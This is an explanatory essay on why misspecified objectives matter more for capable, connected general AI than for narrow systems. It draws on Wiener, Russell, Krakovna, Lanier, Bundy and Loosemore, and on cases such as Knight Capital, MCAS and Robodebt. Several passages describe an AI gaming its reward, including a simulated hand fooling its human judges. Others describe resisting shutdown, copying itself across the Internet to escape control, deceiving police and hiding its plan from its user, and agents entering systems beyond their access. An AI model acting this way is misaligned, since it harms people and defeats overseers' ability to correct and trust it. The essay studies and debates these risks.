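# Why a highly capable general AI could be dangerous even though most narrow AI failures are trivial

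## What the argument claims and who made it

People often leave something out when they tell an artificial intelligence (AI) system what to achieve, and the system then does what they said instead of what they meant. Most known cases are harmless. For example, a game-playing program piles up points in a way its makers never intended, and someone notices and rewrites the scoring rule. Since 1960, some mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that the same kind of error becomes dangerous in a system that is good at many tasks and has access to the networks people depend on. They argue that even if the mistake is no bigger, such a system has more power to act on it.

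### Terms

Suppose that a traveller has a morning flight and leaves the trip to the airport to a machine.

A *narrow AI* is a system built for one task or a small set of tasks. The navigation program on the traveller's phone is one, because it only finds routes. The linguist Bender (2026), who complains that "artificial intelligence" still lacks any precise definition, lists other programs called AI, including ones that choose moves in chess or Go, transcribe speech, or match photographs of the same person. A *general AI* could do most of the tasks people do, including ones nobody built it for. A general assistant with the same errand could plan the route, order the taxi, move the traveller's nine o'clock meeting and argue with the airline about a seat. The machine learning researcher Victoria Krakovna (2015) defined the two terms in much this way in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence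 Without an Intelligence Explosion*.

The difference between narrow and general AI is a matter of degree. Krakovna described the systems of 2015 as narrow, but that description is now dated, because a single language model can translate, write code and operate a web browser.

The traveller's *true objective* is to be at the gate on time, unhurt, at a bearable price, with nobody else hurt. Few people would think to write all of that down, and some of it is hard to measure, so the machine gets a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in such as the number of minutes to the terminal. This proxy is *misspecified* because it omits things the traveller cares about. Krakovna gives a similar example of a self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible by someone who put no value on speed limits or pedestrians. When a system scores well on the proxy in a way that defeats the true objective,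 researchers call it *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. *Unintended consequence* is a broader term for any effect that the designers and users did not want, whether or not the system aimed at it. If the navigation program sends ten thousand drivers down the same quiet street, the resulting jam is an unintended consequence but not reward hacking.

*Competence*, or capability, is how well a system finds and carries out ways to reach an objective, and across how many kinds of situation. *Connectivity* is the networks, accounts, tools, machines and people that the system can read from or act on. The navigation program reads maps and traffic data but acts only on a screen. An assistant with access to the traveller's email, bank card and telephone line can act on much more. If it takes a series of actions with such tools to finish a task, it is an *AI agent*. A system can be high in either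 competence or connectivity and low in the other, such as a simple program that controls traffic lights.

### The premises

With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. The objectives that people give to AI systems leave out or misweight some of what people care about.
2. A more competent system finds more ways to satisfy its objective, and some of the additional ways do harm that the objective does not count.
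3. Connection to networks, machines and people widens what the system's actions can affect.
4. Some of those effects come too fast, or last too long, for anyone to undo them in time.
5. So a fault that is trivial in a narrow system can be grave in a general one.

If a navigation program's proxy is "fewest minutes to the terminal", its worst result is perhaps a detour down a residential lane to save forty seconds, and the driver can ignore the advice. The proxy gives no weight to other people, and the same omission could cause serious harm in a general assistant that can make phone calls. The assistant could spend half a minute reporting a fake gas leak on the airport road so that the police clear it of other traffic. By the time anyone found out that there was no leak, an ambulance might have had to take a longer route.

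The premise about competence depends on a further assumption. A more competent system has more ways to reach an objective, but these include more harmless ways. A better planner may find a faster legal route, for example. The argument holds only if some harmful way scores at least as well on the proxy as the harmless ones. A more competent system may also be better at working out what the traveller meant, and several critics rest their case on that. The argument concludes only that a small fault can have grave results, and leaves open how often to expect them.

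### How the argument developed

The part of the argument about time came first, in Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He rejected the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it. His evidence was a checkers program that learned from the record of its games and could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training. He thought such machines could overcome some of their designers' limitations and so be both effective and dangerous.

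Wiener worried that a machine may act faster than people can understand what it is doing, so that criticism of its behaviour, though always possible in principle, comes too late to matter. He compared this to a driver who reacts only once the car has hit the wall. An off switch is not enough, because people also need the information to know when to use it. Wiener gave the example of a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but still be unable to stand because he cannot sense his body's position. He concluded that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to step in, its users had better make sure beforehand that they have given it the goal they actually want, and not a "colorful imitation" of it.

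He gave two examples from outside fairy tales. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner by piling up unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that has learned to fight a nuclear war by playing war games may win on points without the country surviving, because the rules of the games do not match what the country wants.

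Both machines are narrow. One makes bottles and the other plays a war game, and the second is much worse because it controls missiles. In Wiener's version, then, the danger comes almost entirely from the incomplete objective and the lack of time, its severity depends on the equipment the machine controls, and breadth of ability hardly matters.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). It has no will, he argued, and apart from occasional malfunctions it produces only what people put into it. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. This is a good answer to anyone who fears a machine with a will of its own, but it does not address the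 bottle factory. There the owner gave the machine the wrong purpose, and the harm comes from the subsidiary intentions the machine derived from it.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, added breadth and connection to the argument. When the website Edge published an essay by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier in November 2014 and invited replies, Russell wrote *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reprinted its central passage. Russell's concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, where "quality" means the expected utility of the actions. A human designer specifies the utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Russell argued that this function may not match human values, which are hard to define, and that a sufficiently capable system will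 tend to protect its own existence and gather resources because both help with whatever task it has.

Russell then gave a reason to expect harm when an objective leaves something out. He wrote that if a system optimises over *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. On the airport trip, the variables might be minutes, fuel, price, comfort and distance from pedestrians, so *n* is 5. The objective counts only minutes, so *k* is 1. The system will then trade any amount of the other four for any saving of time, however small. If driving half a metre closer to the kerb saves a tenth of a second, it will do so, and it will keep moving closer until some physical limit stops it.

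The word "often" in Russell's sentence allows for exceptions. Minimizing travel time doesn't push the car's choice of radio station to an extreme, because the radio doesn't affect how long the trip takes. A proxy may also happen to protect a good it omits, as when the car avoids a wall only because a crash would make it late. Russell offered no proof with the sentence, but others have since proved versions of it under stated conditions.

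Russell then argued that a "highly capable decision maker" can have "an irreversible impact on humanity", above all if the Internet gives it access to the world's information, to screens in their billions and to "most of our infrastructure". The screens matter because they let the system reach people, who can do things it cannot do itself. In his slides *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell wrote that a system needs no army of robots to affect humanity, because an Internet connection "more than suffices", and that people have such effects "with words".

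In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) made what may be the best objection to the argument's emphasis on competence. He imagined small, cheap killer drones that anyone could print, and thought it would make no difference to the victims whether teenagers, terrorists, an AI system or even a random process launched them. He argued that "the part that causes the problem is the actuator", the device that acts on the physical world, and so society should control the devices and stop worrying about the algorithm. If he is right, the danger depends entirely on what a system is connected to, not on whether it is narrow or general.

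The objection is convincing for drones and also fits Wiener's missiles. It works less well when an object is harmless until somebody thinks of a dangerous use for it, like the ordinary telephone line in the airport example. The navigation program could have had the same line and done nothing with it, because a route-finder cannot make a plan that involves the police. A regulator can list killer drones and restrict them, but cannot realistically list everything a good enough planner might use to reach its goal. Lanier and Russell would probably still disagree on the factual question of how much harm requires that kind of planning and how much requires only a bad program in charge of a big machine.

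Russell restated the argument five years later with more emphasis on scale. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, he wrote that people cannot specify objectives completely and correctly, and that they cannot foresee or prevent the harm when machines pursue a wrong objective globally and with superhuman ability. He said this was already happening with social-media algorithms, which are designed to maximise clicks and learn to change users' preferences to do so. These algorithms are narrow but have enormous reach. The example illustrates an omitted variable well, but as evidence about general AI it has the same limit as the bottle factory.

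Krakovna's 2015 essay is the one that moves explicitly from narrow to general systems. She lists six dangers of general AI, two of which bear directly on the premises. Under unintended consequences, she points out that narrow systems already give people what they asked for instead of what they wanted. For example, an evolved circuit that was supposed to oscillate instead picked up signals from nearby computers. A general AI would be "more opaque and more powerful", so its unintended consequences "would likely be far worse". Opacity delays when people notice a fault, which is Wiener's problem again, and power gives the system more harmful routes to choose from. Krakovna's "likely" is a judgement based on extrapolation, since the circuit is evidence that the error happens but not of how the damage grows as systems improve.

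Her point on containment gives a reason for the premise that people may be unable to undo the effects. A general AI with Internet access could break into thousands of computers and copy itself onto them, which would make it difficult or impossible to shut down. Computer viruses already pose a milder form of this problem. She therefore advised developers to keep any system near general intelligence off the Internet, but doubted that they would. Large systems run on clusters or in the cloud, which are harder to isolate than a single machine, and the precautions would be inconvenient enough to tempt many researchers to skip them. Her doubt about developers has held up well. Companies now promote AI agents for their ability to use the Internet, and in 2026 some agents got into outside systems that nobody had meant them to enter.

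### Malice, consciousness and the intelligence explosion

None of the premises is about what the machine feels. The assistant that reports the false gas leak has no hostility toward the ambulance, which is simply not part of its objective. Krakovna (2014) described this as "competence, not malice" in the slides *AI risk*, and Russell likewise asked the audience of his slides to assume only competent decision making. The machine doesn't need to be conscious either. In his reply on Edge, Russell wrote that the main concern was not "spooky emergent consciousness". In his later article, even resistance to being switched off, which sounds like fear of death, follows from the objective alone, because a machine that is switched off cannot get the traveller to the airport.

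An *intelligence explosion* is a different kind of assumption, about events rather than minds. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine cleverer than any person would design a still better machine, and so on, until human intelligence was far behind. Many readers know the case for AI risk in this form. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* summarises the version in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which AI might advance very quickly from high-level machine intelligence to something much more intelligent than people, and leave one extremely powerful agent with the wrong objectives. Krakovna noticed that sceptics would call the explosion far-fetched and then dismiss the whole subject. She thought an explosion fairly likely, but wrote that she would expect general AI to threaten humanity's existence even if she knew an explosion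 was impossible.

Krakovna is logically right that the argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion, since no premise on the list requires self-improvement. But the argument is weaker without one. If progress is gradual, people will probably live among many systems of similar ability, from different makers, and will have a chance to learn from the failures of weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. The premise that effects may outrun correction then needs separate support, whereas an explosion would have guaranteed it. Krakovna's answer was that governments and universities react slowly, and might not keep up with a system that reached human level or beyond over months or even years. That is plausible, but a reader who trusts institutions more than she does can accept the rest of her essay and be much less worried.

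### Frequency and severity

The argument is compatible with the common reply that better systems make fewer mistakes, which may well be true. The expected loss per task is the *frequency* of failure (how often a system fails) multiplied by its *severity* (the harm that one failure does), so fewer failures don't necessarily mean a smaller expected loss.

In an invented example, a narrow booking program fails on one trip in 100, and each failure costs $100, say for a second taxi. The expected loss is 1/100 × $100, or $1 a trip. A general assistant fails on one trip in 10,000, but each failure costs $1 million. The expected loss is 1/10,000 × $1 million, or $100 a trip. The assistant fails a hundredth as often, but its expected loss is 100 times higher because each failure costs 10,000 times as much.

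Other invented figures give the opposite result. If each of the assistant's failures cost $1,000, its expected loss would be ten cents a trip, a tenth of the booking program's. The two would break even at $10,000 a failure. Invented figures can't show which kind of real system is more dangerous, but they do show that the dispute is about whether severity grows faster than reliability as systems become more competent and better connected.

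It also shows why ordinary experience is a poor guide to the answer. The user of the booking program sees about ten failures over 1,000 trips. The user of the assistant has roughly a 90% chance of seeing none over the same number of trips, and will reasonably call it the better product. A tester would need about 30,000 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the assistant's failures.

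An average also assumes that someone can absorb the loss and carry on. Where nobody can recover, it is more useful to know the chance that the failure will have happened at least once by a given date. At a rate of one in 10,000, that chance is about 63% over 10,000 trips. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, distinguished narrow from general AI by whether recovery is possible. After reviewing reported AI failures, they compared those of narrow systems to breaches of computer security, which are moderate and survivable, so reducing their number is a sensible aim. They wrote that a single failure of a superintelligent system might allow no recovery, so the only acceptable number is zero, which they thought unattainable. They also expected failures to become more frequent as well as more serious. The argument does not depend on failures becoming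 more frequent, since the assistant in the example does its damage while failing less often.

### What evidence could test

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has closely examined the classic arguments about AI risk, doubts that they are strong evidence. According to FHI's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he finds that most of them rely on fuzzy concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments. The false gas leak is a toy thought experiment. One remedy is to assess each premise separately, because different kinds of evidence bear on them.

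The record of narrow failures can establish whether people leave things out of objectives and how bad the results are when a narrow system controls a large machine or reaches a large audience, but not what added competence would do. Mathematical results can establish when stronger pursuit of an incomplete objective makes matters worse under certain assumptions, though whether real systems meet those assumptions has to be checked separately. The most direct test of the premise about competence is an experiment that holds the objective fixed and varies the system's ability, but such experiments usually take place in small artificial worlds where there is little to damage.

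The best evidence for the premises about reach and time may involve no AI at all. Power cuts and faulty software updates show how far one fault can travel under *tight coupling*, where parts are linked so directly that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. They don't show whether an AI system would cause such a fault. Tests of AI agents on simulated or live networks are more relevant because they combine competence with connection, but a responsible tester removes the possibility of lasting harm, which is what the premise about time concerns. Real incidents include that possibility, and they also show how long people took to notice and whether they managed to stop the system. However, there are few of them, and nobody can rerun one with a weaker system to see what competence contributed.

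The gravest form of the conclusion is *loss of control*, in which people cannot reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. No one would want to test that at full scale, so the evidence for it will stay indirect. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reports that Russell thought the case needed only a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility", not proof. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to study a danger, but too low for deciding how probable the danger is or how much to give up to avoid it.

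## Failures of narrow systems, trivial and serious

Most versions of the argument start from narrow systems that fail harmlessly, as many do. But a narrow trading program cost one firm more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and a narrow flight-control program helped cause two airliner crashes. Narrowness alone therefore can't explain why other failures were harmless.

### Harmless failures

The evolved circuit that Krakovna cited began as Paul Layzell's attempt to make an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, but Layzell wanted to do without one. He used an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a batch of random designs, recombines the best ones with small changes, and repeats this many times. A computer built each design from ten real transistors by opening and closing switches on a circuit board, then measured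 the output.

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, explain that ten transistors are very unlikely to oscillate by chance, so Layzell could not get the process going by rewarding oscillation alone. He therefore gave credit for a strong output of any kind, even noise. For frequencies above 60 hertz, the score was:

*a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (*f*target − |*f*target − *f*|)

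Here *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency over 20 readings, *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest of those readings, and *k* is a constant. The fraction equals 1 when the frequency is steady, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency matches the target of 25,000 hertz. The formula does not depend on where the signal comes from.

Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, but some circuits scored well with a faint signal whose frequency wandered. They had apparently picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them. The metal tracks on the circuit board had acted as an aerial. The 20 readings took only two milliseconds, so the signal looked steady.

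Little could go wrong as a result, because the circuit could only put out a small voltage, and the researchers checked its output with an oscilloscope. But the circuits could still interact with other equipment in the room. In earlier experiments, some stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, because it had been their electrical path to ground. Others failed when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite extensive filtering of the power supply. People were safe because the circuits could do so little, not because anyone had isolated them.

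The boat-racing program in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) had a simpler fault in its objective. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself towards those that earn more reward. The reward was the score in the game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for finishing it. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

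The program could only steer a boat in a game, and restarting the game undid all the damage. Anyone watching could see that the boat was not racing. OpenAI called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in that setting.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drew on a list of about 60 such cases. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking and did no harm. A fuller reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the block to line up with the blue one. A person asking for a stack of blocks would never think to add these conditions.

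Another case from the list shows that human checks can fail. A simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object, and people watching through a camera judged whether it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The program's reward depended on their judgment, but they saw only what the camera showed. The harm was small because both the hand and the object were simulated.

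### Serious failures

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split incoming orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new trading scheme. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's administrative order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers.

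The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that made Power Peg stop when an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg afterward. So when orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server on 1 August, it kept sending smaller orders to the exchanges without checking how many shares Knight had already traded.

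The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could stop the orders. While the router was still trading, staff who didn't understand what was happening removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. Wiener had warned that an off switch is of little use to people in that position. The SEC (2013) announced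 that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 involved a poor proxy as well as a lack of controls. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes the official investigation by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

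That rule makes sense if high volume means there are many willing buyers, which was not the case that afternoon. Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, and the seller's program responded to the increased volume by selling faster. Soon afterwards they passed contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

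The E-mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes, and the selling spread to individual shares. A few sold for a penny and others for $100,000. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level.

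In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared the E-mini trades of that day with those of the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. In a May 2014 version of the study, they concluded that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it. The seller's role is also in dispute. The data firm Nanex argues that the seller never placed orders that demanded an immediate sale, while two other economists found that half of its orders did.

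The deadliest case is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up in some steep manoeuvres. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure how steeply the nose was pointing. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor wrongly showed the nose far too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down while the pilots tried to raise it. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

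During development, Boeing had increased the distance MCAS could move the stabiliser in one step, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. It had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Indonesian investigators found that the Lion Air aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight, when the crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. So pilots could sometimes stop MCAS, but they had little time and no description of what was happening. Boeing's later version compares two sensors, acts only once each time they show the nose too high, and cannot overpower the pilots.

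Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, harmed people over several years. From 2015 to 2019, the government used annual income from tax records to check benefits that depended on income in each fortnight. When it lacked the fortnightly figures, it often divided the annual income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and lived on benefits for the other half. Their annual income of $26,000 averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights, so the calculation would show $1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, even though they had correctly reported none.

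Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission later heard about recipients who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The debt calculation was simple enough for any recipient to check by hand, but recipients had to prove that the debt was wrong.

None of these four failures required a system that learns or plans, so calling them AI disasters stretches the term. Power Peg was old code without a working stop condition, the mutual fund's program followed a rule about volume, MCAS was a fixed control rule, and Robodebt performed a division. The high-frequency traders' programs were more sophisticated, but the regulators' explanation of the Flash Crash doesn't depend on any program having learned. The four cases are still useful here because they show how much harm a program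 can do with almost no competence.

### Competence and authority

| System | Competence | Authority to act | Speed | People affected | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved radio | Found a signal source that nobody had considered | Put out a small voltage | Milliseconds per test | None | Yes |
| Boat-racing program | Outscored people at one game | Steer a boat in a game | Speed of the game | None | Yes, by restarting |
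| Simulated grasping hand | Misled the people judging it | Move a simulated hand | Speed of the simulation | None | Yes, by restarting |
| Knight's order router | Could not tell when an order was complete | Trade with the firm's money, without an automatic stop | 4 million trades in 45 minutes | One firm and those who traded with it | Only at a loss of over $460 million |
| Flash Crash selling program | Ignored price and time | Sell $4.1 billion of futures | About 20 minutes | Investors across US markets | Largely |
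| MCAS | Could not detect a faulty sensor | Move the stabiliser against the pilots | Seconds per movement | 346 killed | No |
| Robodebt | Averaged a year's income | Raise debts against citizens | Years | About 433,000 | Refunds, but not the deaths |

In these cases, the severity of the harm depended on what the system controlled. The programs that found clever ways to score well could damage almost nothing, while those that did serious harm were simple but controlled money, an aircraft or a government's debt claims. This fits Lanier's view that the trouble lies in the actuator. Speed matters less than Wiener's warning might suggest. Robodebt was slow enough for people to complain about it for years, and it lasted because the officials who could have stopped it kept it going.

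Still, the table can't show that competence is harmless, since none of its systems combined inventive search with authority over something valuable. Laboratories ran their programs in toy worlds, and companies and governments gave real power to programs they believed were predictable. As systems become more capable, people are likely to trust them with more, so competence could indirectly make failures more severe. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes the related prediction that correct specification will matter more as developers use machine learning in higher-stakes settings.

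An earlier sale by the same mutual fund company suggests that a more competent seller, one that took account of falling prices, would have done less damage in the Flash Crash. The company had made that sale, also very large, within the previous year, using human traders together with programs that considered price and time as well as volume. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May, a cruder program sold 75,000 in 20 minutes. The comparison is rough because the market was already under stress on 6 May and people were involved throughout the earlier sale.

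### Yampolskiy's timeline

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker compiled a timeline of 16 AI failures from 1959 to 2016. They expected the growth in the frequency and severity of such failures to be "proportionate to AIs' capability". They included only the first example of each kind of failure, and only failures of the intelligence a system was supposed to have. They left out hacking and other deliberate causes.

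They saw an exponential trend in the dates. Ten of the 16 entries come from 2015 and 2016, the year they published, and only three come from before 2010. AI was spreading fast, so failures may well have become more common, but recent failures are also easier to find and remember. The list also includes only the first example of each kind of failure, so it can't be used to measure how often each kind happens.

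The timeline gives even less support to the claim about severity. Its 1983 entry describes a Soviet early-warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack, and few later entries could have ended as badly. The 2016 entries include a fatal crash involving a self-driving car and a game of Go that AlphaGo lost to a human champion. AlphaGo was far more capable than the Soviet system, but its loss had no serious consequence. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker did not score capability or severity, so the claim that they rise in proportion is a forecast.

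They made this forecast because they expected a general AI to have all the failures of narrow systems, along with new ones that arise from combinations of tasks. This is a good reason to expect more kinds of failure, but not to expect each kind to remain as common, because a general system may do some of the tasks more reliably than the narrow ones did.

Any list like this depends on what counts as AI. The timeline attributes the Flash Crash to "complex AI stock trading software", although the program that began the selling followed a rule that fits in one sentence. A stricter definition of AI would remove that entry, while a looser one would add Knight, MCAS and Robodebt and make the recent record look much worse. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker admitted that the list could grow almost without limit, since on the most extreme reading any program with an "if statement" is a narrow AI and all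 its bugs are AI failures.

Other collections have their own biases. Krakovna's list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, includes only behaviours that are clearly hacks and leaves out solutions that are merely poor. It is therefore useful for finding ingenious failures, but not for estimating how often systems fail in dull ways. The AI Incident Database lists the boat-racing program as an incident that happened after deployment, although OpenAI was only running an experiment in a game. A count of incidents would give the boat the same weight as a fatal accident. None of these lists records how often systems worked, so they can't provide the failure rates needed to compare expected losses.

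### Machines too stupid for the job

Alan Bundy, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, argued in 2017 that people were worrying about the wrong machines. In his view, intelligence has many dimensions, and a machine can be superb on one and useless on the others. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not move the pieces on a physical board. When people see a machine win at chess or Go, Bundy argued, they assume it is clever in other ways and trust it with things it can't do. For example, a medical program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its knowledge.

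Bundy thought that such mistakes threatened individuals but not humanity, unless people were foolish enough to let a dumb machine control weapons of mass destruction. His example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan from 1983 to shoot down Soviet missiles soon after launch. The system would have had to act within seconds, too fast for a person to check it. Bundy was one of many computer scientists who warned that a false alarm might start the war the system was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but people had been there to stop a response.

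All four serious cases fit Bundy's account. Each program kept applying a rule after the rule had stopped making sense, and people had given the program more authority than it could handle. Bundy's forecast that AI would remain a collection of specialised machines for the foreseeable future has held up less well, since single language models now do many kinds of work. His main remedy was for AI systems to recognise when a task is beyond their abilities and warn the user. Doing that is itself an ability, so his argument implies that at least some improvements in ability make machines safer.

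*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, makes a different case against waiting for general AI. It accepts that loss of control depends on general AI, but argues that expertise in one dangerous field is enough for disaster. An expert who wants to develop a new biological weapon needs a model that is good at biology, whether or not it can do anything else. The article makes the same point about large-scale cyber attacks. The danger in these cases is a very competent model used for a terrible purpose, rather than the incompetent machine Bundy feared.

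This is a good objection to the view that narrow AI can only do minor damage. But in the biology and cyber attack examples, a person supplies the harmful goal and much of the planning, so we learn little from these examples about what happens when an ordinary objective leaves something out. Transformer also gives an example without a malicious user. It suggests that the excessive flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o may have played a role in several suicides. That is closer to a misspecified objective, but GPT-4o could talk about almost anything, so it is hardly a narrow system.

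The main reply to Bundy is that competence lets a system find ways to meet its objective that nobody foresaw. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when an objective is slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution far from what the designer wanted, while a weaker algorithm misses it and stays closer to the intention. For example, the smallest of four language models in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* failed to find many types of hack even after training on examples of them. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a system that manages traffic. Its designers may assume, perhaps without noticing, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes, and a clever enough system could find and exploit one. The system might also raise its score by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach than the ones they first wanted.

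The traffic system is hypothetical, but the evolved radio shows that a system doesn't need much intelligence to find an unforeseen way to meet its goal. Although Layzell's algorithm had no model of a radio, it could test each circuit in a few milliseconds and discard the failures without doing any harm. A program that had to try thousands of bad ideas on a real road network would cause chaos, and someone would probably switch it off before it found anything useful. A system that can predict the likely results of its options can search through them without anyone noticing, then carry out only the one it chooses.

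This also makes it harder to limit authority. Knight could have protected itself with an automatic cap on orders, because its router could only send orders and Knight knew where they left the system. The traffic system's designers might permit it only to change the lights, but a security hole could let it control much more. What it could actually control would then depend partly on its competence. Layzell's circuits did this on a small scale when they used the tracks on a circuit board as an aerial.

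## Does greater competence make an AI safer?

Bundy thought that a machine that could recognise its own limits would be safer than one that could not. Other critics go further. Some say that any system clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to avoid the mistake, and others say that nobody would give much power to a system that kept making it.

### Knowing what people meant

In the airport example, the assistant reports a fake gas leak because its objective counts only minutes. Many people find this odd because an assistant that can work out how to deceive the police should also be able to work out that the traveller wouldn't want it to. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls the supposed mistake in such examples the fallacy of "dumb superintelligence", and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has made a similar objection.

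Richard Loosemore developed this objection in detail in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He discussed a scenario in which designers tell an AI system to make people happy, and it forcibly connects everyone to a supply of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure. Loosemore wrote that if a person proposed this, most others would take it as a sign of insanity. Yet the scenario's defenders think a system far more intelligent than any person might do it.

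Loosemore's remedy was "checking code", which compares the system's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote many of the early essays on AI risk, had considered such a check and worried that the system might rewire its programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore asked why the system would not have to check with the programmers before rewiring them. He thought the scenario worked only because Yudkowsky had assumed, without saying so, that efficiency ranked above the check, and that a designer could easily reverse that order.

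Loosemore also argued that the scenario contradicts itself. A superintelligent system would know that its reasoning can go wrong, and its programmers would be telling it that the dopamine plan was one such error. To carry out the plan anyway, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not. Loosemore called this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He added that a machine that could ignore such an obvious inconsistency would have ignored others throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

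*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replies to Loosemore that Yudkowsky's scenario doesn't depend on that doctrine. Yudkowsky expects the system to listen to the protests and correctly conclude that the programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. This conclusion doesn't change what the system does, because nobody built it to do what its programmers want.

Suppose the airport assistant is comparing two plans. The ordinary route takes 40 minutes, and the fake gas leak cuts the trip to 31. One version of the assistant is 70% sure that the traveller would object to the lie, and a more competent version is 99.9% sure. If the objective counts only minutes, both versions choose the lie because it is nine minutes faster, and the better prediction makes no difference. Better prediction might even make things worse, since an assistant that foresees the objection can also foresee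 that the traveller will cancel the plan unless the assistant hides it.

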